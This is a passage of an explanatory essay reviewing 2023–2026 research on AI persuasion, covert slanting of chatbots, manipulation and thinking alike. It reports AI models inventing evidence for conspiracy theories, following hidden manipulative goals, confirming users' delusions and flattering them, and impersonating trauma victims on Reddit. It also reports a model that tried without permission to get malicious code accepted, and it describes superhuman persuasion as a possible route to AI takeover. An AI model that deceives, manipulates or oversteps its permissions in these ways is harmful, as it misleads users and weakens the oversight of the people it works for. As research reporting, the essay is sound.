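These results seem to conflict with Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, who found that AI and humans were equally persuasive. They combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, each of which compared AI directly with human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues expressed the results in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*:

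g ≈ (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

After a small correction for sample size, the combined result was 0.02, a tiny lead for the AI, and the true average could easily be zero.

The average mostly reflects older technology. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude Sonnet 3.7. About 40% of the participants were in studies that used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single message and could not reply. As Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the early ones favored humans, and the running average then rose to about zero. If AI keeps improving, an average over several years will lag behind the latest models.

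The results behind the average also varied widely, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences among the studies rather than chance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of these differences to the model, the topic and whether people could reply, and says these factors are why newer experiments find AI ahead. Hölbling and colleagues' analysis does point to an advantage for conversation, but it estimated the effects of several factors at once from only twelve results. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason to be careful with it.

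Old models and single messages cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly half the participants came from one study in which people had live conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers have also become better at instructing the models. Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to focus on giving information, because the *Science* study had found that this worked best. An AI that is only as persuasive as humans can still be useful to a campaign if it costs less. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who ran the Claude Sonnet 3.7 study, estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

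Hackenburg and colleagues' figures will go out of date too. Their last conversations took place in May 2026, and the models included ChatGPT-4o, which was already old by then. But if persuasion depends mainly on supplying information quickly, better models may bring smaller gains in persuasion, because people can read only so much in 15 minutes.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that persuades by supplying facts does better when the facts are on its side. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Another AI system fact-checked the theories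 and classified 91% of them as false.

A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards researchers had removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard model, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

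One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. Most people moved much less. The average effect was similar whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory, but 16% of participants moved toward its side by 40 points or more when it argued against one, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

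Costello and colleagues also express the 13.6-point rise as 1.19 standard deviations. This figure isn't comparable to Hölbling and colleagues' 0.02, because it measures how much people's beliefs changed over a conversation, not the difference between AI and human persuaders. Costello and colleagues had also picked people who were unsure, so nearly everyone started near the middle of the scale and the standard deviation was small. Committed believers and firm skeptics would probably have been harder to move.

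In the first three experiments, the researchers told misled participants what the AI had done, and a second conversation with an AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before participants heard any argument. The participant who had reached 99% dropped to 10%. These corrections came immediately and addressed each falsehood specifically. Someone misled by an AI in ordinary life might never get a correction, or might get one a year later from a source they distrust.

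In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, arguing for the conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. In conversations where the AI was told to argue for the theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of those conversations, it did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts.

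The remaining 4.6 points are worrying in a different way, because the AI produced them mostly with true statements. It could mention that a government had once lied about a secret program and leave out the evidence that the government was telling the truth this time. That would be manipulation, even though a fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would find little to object to.

In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they argued against one. Both effects were larger than GPT-4o's, although Costello and colleagues recruited the participants separately and had explicitly allowed the new models to invent evidence. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the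 theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a capable model can refuse to mislead people, but in early 2026 most companies' models did not.

People's beliefs also changed differently from what they were willing to tell others. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting the conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points for Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be reluctant to repeat something they suspect will embarrass them, even if they have privately started to believe it.

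Trust in AI made people easier to persuade in both directions. People who used AI often were harder to persuade, possibly because they had seen it make mistakes. Political views made no reliable difference.

### Telling an AI to manipulate

Costello and colleagues let the AI lie about facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a wider range of tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

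Participants gave an opinion and then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards that favored one side. The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money into a risky fund. In one version they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards they asked participants to act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to try a supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious.

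The effects varied a good deal by subject. On public policy, both versions of the AI were better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate. On investments, both versions strengthened and reversed more people's views than the cards did, and persuaded more people to stake part of their bonus. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views, and neither version made people more willing to spend money. Participants found the AI repetitive on health, and the health cards were invented customer reviews, which may have been unusually persuasive.

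When told to manipulate people, the AI used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the manipulative instructions often did not make it more successful. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on any measure. The instructions mainly made the AI better at strengthening existing views about investments and reversing views about supplements.

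Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups or made people doubt what was going on around them. These are only correlations, and the AI might have appealed to guilt because a person was already resisting.

The results from India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, sometimes in unexpected ways. On policy and health, for example, Indian participants were more willing to act even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Most other evidence on AI persuasion comes from Western countries, so it may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

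### Changing a belief and controlling it

Unlike Rafferty's dictator, the AI models in these experiments did not need to read anyone's state of mind to change their opinions, and more information about a person made the models only slightly more persuasive. Anyone who can get people to talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes can shift their opinions by about ten points, at least for a while.

That is still a long way from control. Even after talking to the more persuasive AI models, about half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it. Most of the average shift had disappeared ten months later. A lasting change would presumably require repeated conversations, and nobody has yet shown whether repetition would strengthen the effect or just make people tired of the subject. The participants were also paid to take part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals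 in lab settings*, and Tadepalli both doubt that AI has had the same success outside the laboratory.

It is harder to say whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them. It mostly gave them reasons, which they could read at their own pace and reject, as many did. Inventing evidence for a conspiracy theory is plainly manipulation. A stream of mostly accurate claims, arriving at more than two a minute, is difficult to classify because nobody could check them all during the conversation.

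Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, and these have different implications for autonomy. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people would be weighing reasons. But they might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without considering what is on it. A belief formed this way would be close to an induced one. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right.

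Some of the largest changes brought people closer to the truth, with many giving up a false belief after one conversation. This suggests that AI persuasion is not simply a threat to independent thought. However, the participants who gave up a conspiracy theory usually had no better way to check the AI's claims than those who adopted one. Whether participants ended up with a true belief depended largely on the AI's instructions and whether it followed them.

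This gives the companies that build the models considerable power. GPT-5.2 refused to promote most conspiracy theories because of how OpenAI had built it, and a company could also build a model that refused to argue for higher taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not solve this problem. Even if two rival campaigns both used the best model, its developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model would defend. Competition between companies would limit this power, since people could hear the other side from another model. The power would be much greater if nearly everyone relied on one assistant, because the corrections that Costello and colleagues found so effective would have to come from the same source as the errors.

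Average effects are also a poor guide to attempts to influence one important person. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried, without permission, to persuade the maintainer of a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code. Such an attempt can succeed if one person agrees once, even if their beliefs don't change for long.

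## Whether AI changes beliefs in ordinary use

Most people in those experiments had agreed to spend several minutes arguing about politics. A shared mind would influence its members all day, mostly while they were thinking about something else, and often without them noticing. The closest situation researchers can study today is people pursuing their own purposes with an AI assistant that has a hidden slant.

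In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a company could influence users much more discreetly.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested discreet persuasion with a chatbot they built. Much like a commercial assistant, it could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. They paid registered voters, mostly from California and Florida, to use it for four weeks so that the voters would get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

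In the covert group, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user had already brought up a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

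| Shift toward the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| In points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In an imagined yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had 10.6 times the effect of the covert campaign (0.36 / 0.034). If 100 people stood in line from the firmest opponent of basic income to its firmest supporter, the covert campaign would move the person in the middle past about one neighbor, and the open conversation would move them past about 14. But the covert estimate is imprecise. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.069, so the ratio might be closer to five, or far higher than ten.

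Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects. Even so, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen after five weeks.

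Rarity is only part of the explanation. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, the effect on each of them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but did not change their views any more than others did. The arguments may simply have been too short. A typical covert conversation spent 54 words on the policy, compared with 212 in the open one, and Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over human persuaders to the amount of information it supplies.

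Timing may also explain some of the gap. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times its overall size, though these people were not a random sample. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of each effect lasted, but canceled it because the covert effect was so small.

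In the follow-up to the debating experiments, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall to about 0.05, not far from the covert campaign's. A company could also keep a covert campaign going indefinitely. So the ten-to-one ratio is a reasonable comparison of immediate effects, but it may greatly overstate the difference in what people would believe a year later.

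On average, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would lose customers by persuading users covertly, and that stronger persuasion would be easier to detect. But the differences were only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. The risk of losing customers might therefore not deter a company with a strong reason to influence people.

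### What eight weeks cannot show

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on divisive issues, where people have firmer views. They are probably right about abortion and immigration. But many of the beliefs that guide a person's life, such as whether a symptom is serious or a brother-in-law can be trusted, are not political. People raise these subjects themselves, in detail, and often want an answer from the chatbot.

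The experiment also provides little evidence about the effects of years of use. Weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was growing, but the average user had heard about basic income only two or three times. Other research suggests that a slant can build up with much more repetition, although it tested judgments of faces in a laboratory, which are very different from political opinions. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and over 300 rounds their own judgments became more biased.

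Participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the covert campaign began, and they had consented to a study that might expose them to persuasion. Their average trust in it was 3.42 out of 5. People who trusted it seemed to change their views more than people who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about someone who has relied on one assistant for ten years.

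Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot only a restrained written instruction. A company could train its model to be more persuasive, or have it draw on biased sources. It could also slant the model's answers on many topics at once in the same political direction, although this would give outside auditors more chances to notice the slant.

For the question of shared minds, the experiment's most important omission may be the influence of other people. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 participants and for it with 519, scattered across three states. Their friends, families and newspapers stayed as they were. If a chatbot argued the same side with everyone, each person would also hear the idea from others who had come to believe it. An experiment that assigns individuals at random can't measure this effect.

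Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which the subject was certain to come up. In one week of the month of practice, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a positive view of it with some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is five times the effect of the main covert campaign.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

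People who write with AI always supply the subject, so a slanted assistant can favor one side from the start. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest ways of continuing their sentences that favored one side. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts.

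*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people using an assistant slanted toward one opinion were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph supporting that opinion. They were also significantly more likely to say they held it themselves. Tired participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, which could explain the paragraphs. That explanation fits the survey answers less well, because the assistant did not help with the survey.

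Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,582 people on other topics, including standardized testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. The study, first titled *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

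Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not significantly reduce the shift in their attitudes. This surprised Williams-Ceci because both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. Warnings may work better when an AI argues openly. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a brief lesson about AI helped protect people from political persuasion by a chatbot. People can see which claims come from a chatbot and decide to distrust them, but it is less clear what they should distrust in a sentence they wrote half of themselves and completed by accepting suggested text.

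*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might work. Someone writing alone has to search their memory for things to say, while someone with an assistant tends to evaluate and develop its suggestions instead. A woman who opposes the death penalty because of a wrongful conviction in her home town might never recall the case if the assistant has already suggested a sentence about deterrence. She could reject the sentence, but she would be choosing among the assistant's ideas instead of her own.

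These experiments come closer than any others to showing ordinary software inducing a belief. The participants could read every suggestion, so the influence was not hidden as brain stimulation would be. But many ended up with an opinion without knowing where it had come from, and putting it in their own words probably made it feel like theirs.

It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. People don't often write paragraphs about the death penalty, and someone who does so unprompted probably has stronger views than a paid participant. A survey straight after the task also can't show whether the new opinion lasts. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, is more worried about scale, and in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* he calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". The article warns that a biased model with many users could sway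 a whole population. For that to happen, the popular assistants would have to be biased in the same direction on the subjects people write about.

### Hidden aims and quiet listeners

People also ask AI what to buy and how to deal with a quarrel. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions of this kind. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that would make the buyer dependent on it, or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, while others had one with a hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option. The researchers also gave some of the steering assistants a list of psychological tactics.

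In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics barely changed these rates, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that telling Gemini to manipulate people often did not make it more successful.

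Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful, between 76% and 87% depending on the version and the kind of decision. The psychological tactics made the assistant easier to spot in the financial decisions, where 29% of those who faced them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The tactics did not make the assistant much more effective.

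These effects are far larger than those of the covert campaign for or against basic income, probably because the participants here had asked for advice about an unfamiliar choice and had little basis for doubting what they heard. They also had nothing to lose. Someone spending their own money might read a few reviews first, and someone in a real quarrel would know things about the other person that the assistant didn't. With only 233 people divided among six groups, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the neutral and manipulative assistants is too large to be chance.

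People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

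When Tomaino and a co-author asked people why, many said an AI has no real opinions or has fixed ones, so there is no point in trying to change its mind. But as Mill argued, answering an opponent also keeps people aware of the reasons for their own view. Someone who lets a claim pass because they think the chatbot will never concede may come to accept it without weighing it.

This result counts somewhat against the idea that telling people they are dealing with AI will protect them, which is part of the reason for the European disclosure rule. But it shouldn't be generalized too far, because few people care much about when to exercise, and many would surely argue with an AI about their religion or their children. Velez and colleagues also cite research in which chatbots persuaded people less when they seemed politically biased. Knowing that a partner is an AI and knowing that it has an agenda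 may have opposite effects.

### One and a half million conversations with Claude

All of these studies put people in situations arranged by researchers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can also look at what its customers do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, with software that kept the researchers from reading individual users' chats. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying itself.

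They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone "disempowered". Their definition treats this as a matter of degree and covers three kinds of harm:

1. the person has a false picture of reality;
2. the person judges what is good or right in a way that is not true to their own values;
3. the person acts in a way that does not fit those values.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could tell him that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort his picture of reality. It could pressure him into putting jobs first when he cares more about wildlife, which would distort his value judgment. Or it could write a public comment that did not reflect his position, and he could send it without thinking. Following advice is not disempowering in itself. Neither is losing a skill, since someone who relies on satellite navigation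 and has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, they counted reality distortion as severe when Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up, and as mild when it let a small factual error pass. The rates below come from both the paper and the chart in Anthropic's summary.

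| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use. Rates rose with signs that the user was in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

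In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude usually endorsed an idea the user had brought up. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others repeatedly asked whether a partner was a narcissist, and Claude gave them a verdict. In the cases of distorted action, people had Claude write their messages to a lover or a relative and apparently sent them unchanged. Some came back and said they regretted it, using phrases like "it wasn't me".

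Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted or misaligned action in 0.018%. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgment. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to tell it. But the AI classifier could also have overstated the rates. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. Because severe cases are so rare, a few such errors would inflate the rate substantially.

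Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. That share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

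This is a problem because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, on 360 invented conversations written to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. That is better than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but training that relied on this model would not have removed the behavior.

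Velez and colleagues found that users liked a chatbot slightly less when it secretly argued against them, which gives competing companies a reason to avoid covert political campaigns. But users like being agreed with, at least at first, so competition may encourage the flattery that Minow describes.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The cause is unknown. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different kinds of people may have started rating conversations. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and it examined each conversation separately, so it can't show what happened to any user over a year.

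Anthropic stresses that users were not passive victims, since they asked for verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them. This is true, so the findings are poor evidence that a company will implant beliefs of its choosing. They are better evidence for the less obvious danger that Krook and Minow describe, in which people hand over their judgment a little at a time. Someone who always hears "no" when they ask "am I wrong?" chose to ask, but they still lose a chance to find out when they are wrong.

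### Why laboratory effects are hard to find elsewhere

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, every political campaign and intelligence agency has a reason to use it. Tadepalli asks where this persuasion is, and finds no evidence of it outside studies. He thinks the answer matters beyond politics, because persuasion is one of the few loosely defined tasks on which we can compare AI's test results with its effects in the world. If success in the laboratory doesn't carry over, success on tests of other loosely defined tasks, such as research, may not either.

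Simon argues that persuading someone who is already listening is much easier than getting their attention or changing a settled view. The experiments remove the problem of attention by paying people to listen. Data on chatbot use support Simon's point. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude that week concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. In an earlier essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon suggests that a steady loss of trust in institutions is a greater danger than AI swinging an election.

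The lack of visible effects is good evidence that AI is not converting people in large numbers, but weaker evidence against small effects. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people, random assignment and eight weeks to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, and could barely distinguish it from zero. If a popular assistant moved everyone by that much, it could decide a very close election without any ordinary poll showing that the assistant was responsible.

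Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, gives more weight to AI's modest effects in the world than to the experiments, and so rates current AI as better than an average person but worse than an average professional at persuasion in general. This includes building relationships and starting movements as well as winning arguments. Industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the same pace as other office work, and much less eagerly than programmers have, which would be odd if AI were already better at persuasion than their staff.

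Linch also thinks laboratory tests may understate what AI can do, because researchers have to behave ethically and manipulators don't. OpenAI had people rate arguments its model GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later ran the same model on the forum itself without telling users, and it ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. Its accounts pretended to be, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor.

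This is probably the best example of AI changing minds in a real-world setting, and lying may have been one reason it succeeded. But people who post on that forum have already agreed to listen and to consider changing their minds. So the example answers the objection that the experiments are artificial, but not Simon's objection about attention.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI could soon be significantly better at persuasion than the best humans. Linch has in mind a system that is better at politics than Bill Clinton and better at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, not one that takes over the listener's mind with magic words. Such a system could also change what people believe about one another. For example, a general who would never start a coup alone might join one if convinced that all the other generals supported it. If enough generals were convinced,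 the false belief would become true.

Linch thinks superhuman persuasion could help an AI system take power from humans, and could do great harm even if no system tried to. People might come to believe false things just when they most needed to make good decisions about AI, or become attached to values they would have rejected on reflection. Linch has since become somewhat less confident that this ability will arrive before AI can do all of AI research by itself.

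The evidence so far doesn't settle whether Linch is right, because hardly any of it concerns long relationships or whole groups. It does suggest that better arguments alone would not be enough. The covert chatbot failed mainly because its users were talking about something else and left it only a few words to make its case. A more intelligent chatbot would face the same limits if people used it in the same way. They would matter much less for an assistant that people consulted about everything, including what to say to their spouses, as some of Claude's users already do.

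## Whether shared AI makes people think alike

If a whole country consulted one assistant about everything, individual thought could weaken even if the assistant had no slant and never tried to persuade anyone. People would ask different questions for their own reasons, but might end up with much the same ideas because they all drew on one source. Each might also do better work than before, so nobody would have an obvious reason to complain.

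### Why a group needs variety

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k people are right. If all 101 copy one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because the group really has just one opinion.

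The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind this in 1785. It assumes that the question has a right answer, that all votes count equally, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each person had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time. The assumption that mistakes are independent is the least realistic, since people read the same newspapers and talk to each other.

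Even a little copying makes the majority much less accurate. If 20 of the 101 follow the adviser and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 73% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, all 20 of those votes are wrong, and the other voters outweigh them only about a third of the time.

AI systems are right far more than 60% of the time on many questions. If everyone copies an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. The group does better when everyone copies the adviser only if the adviser is right more than 98% of the time. AI may already be that reliable on many factual questions, but probably not at predicting which untested idea will work.

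This is a problem for Danaher and Petersen's claim that merged minds would solve problems better. People with a high degree of rational unity share their beliefs and reasoning, so a vote among 101 of them would be little more reliable than one person's judgment. Merging could still help by pooling evidence. If one engineer has inspected a bridge's cables and another its foundations, a mind that knew what both had found would probably judge the bridge better than either engineer. But nobody else would be left to notice a flaw in that mind's reasoning. As described earlier, mixed groups of doctors and language models diagnosed better mainly because the doctors and the models made different mistakes.

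### Different chatbots, similar answers

People could keep some variety by using different assistants, if the assistants gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They took about 26,000 questions, each with many possible good answers, from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and called the set Infinity-Chat. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 language models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that let its answers vary.

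To measure sameness, they used software that turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two answers with lists *a* and *b*,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When one model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

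For each question, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 that the 25 models gave. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. They came from about eight models on average.

These numbers are hard to interpret, because any two sensible answers to the same question have something in common. Answers to different questions had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took pairs of answers that gave clearly different ideas in response to the same question, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to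 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under settings meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question.

The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models, when asked for a metaphor about time, mostly called it a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers from 43 of the models and found a river in 90% of those answers and weaving in only 3%. This corrects the description but hardly suggests more variety. However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the study didn't measure how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

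In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Judged one at a time, the models were at least as original as the people. But the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even when the comparison included only seven models from seven different companies. The tests ask for words or short ideas, so a shared writing style is unlikely to explain the similarity. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were early by today's standards.

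Better instructions may help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers were impossible to classify.

Training may be part of the cause. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a large set and found that the raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The programs that score answers during training matched human ratings less well in these cases. A program that consistently favored one of several equally good answers would train a model to keep giving that answer. But the study did not establish why models give similar answers, and the models also learn from much of the same text.

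All of this evidence is about models rather than people. Someone who asks for a metaphor can reject the river metaphor and think of another, and many of a person's other thoughts may never involve a chatbot.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, the stories were eight sentences long, and some writers could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from an AI. Outside readers rated the stories by writers with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

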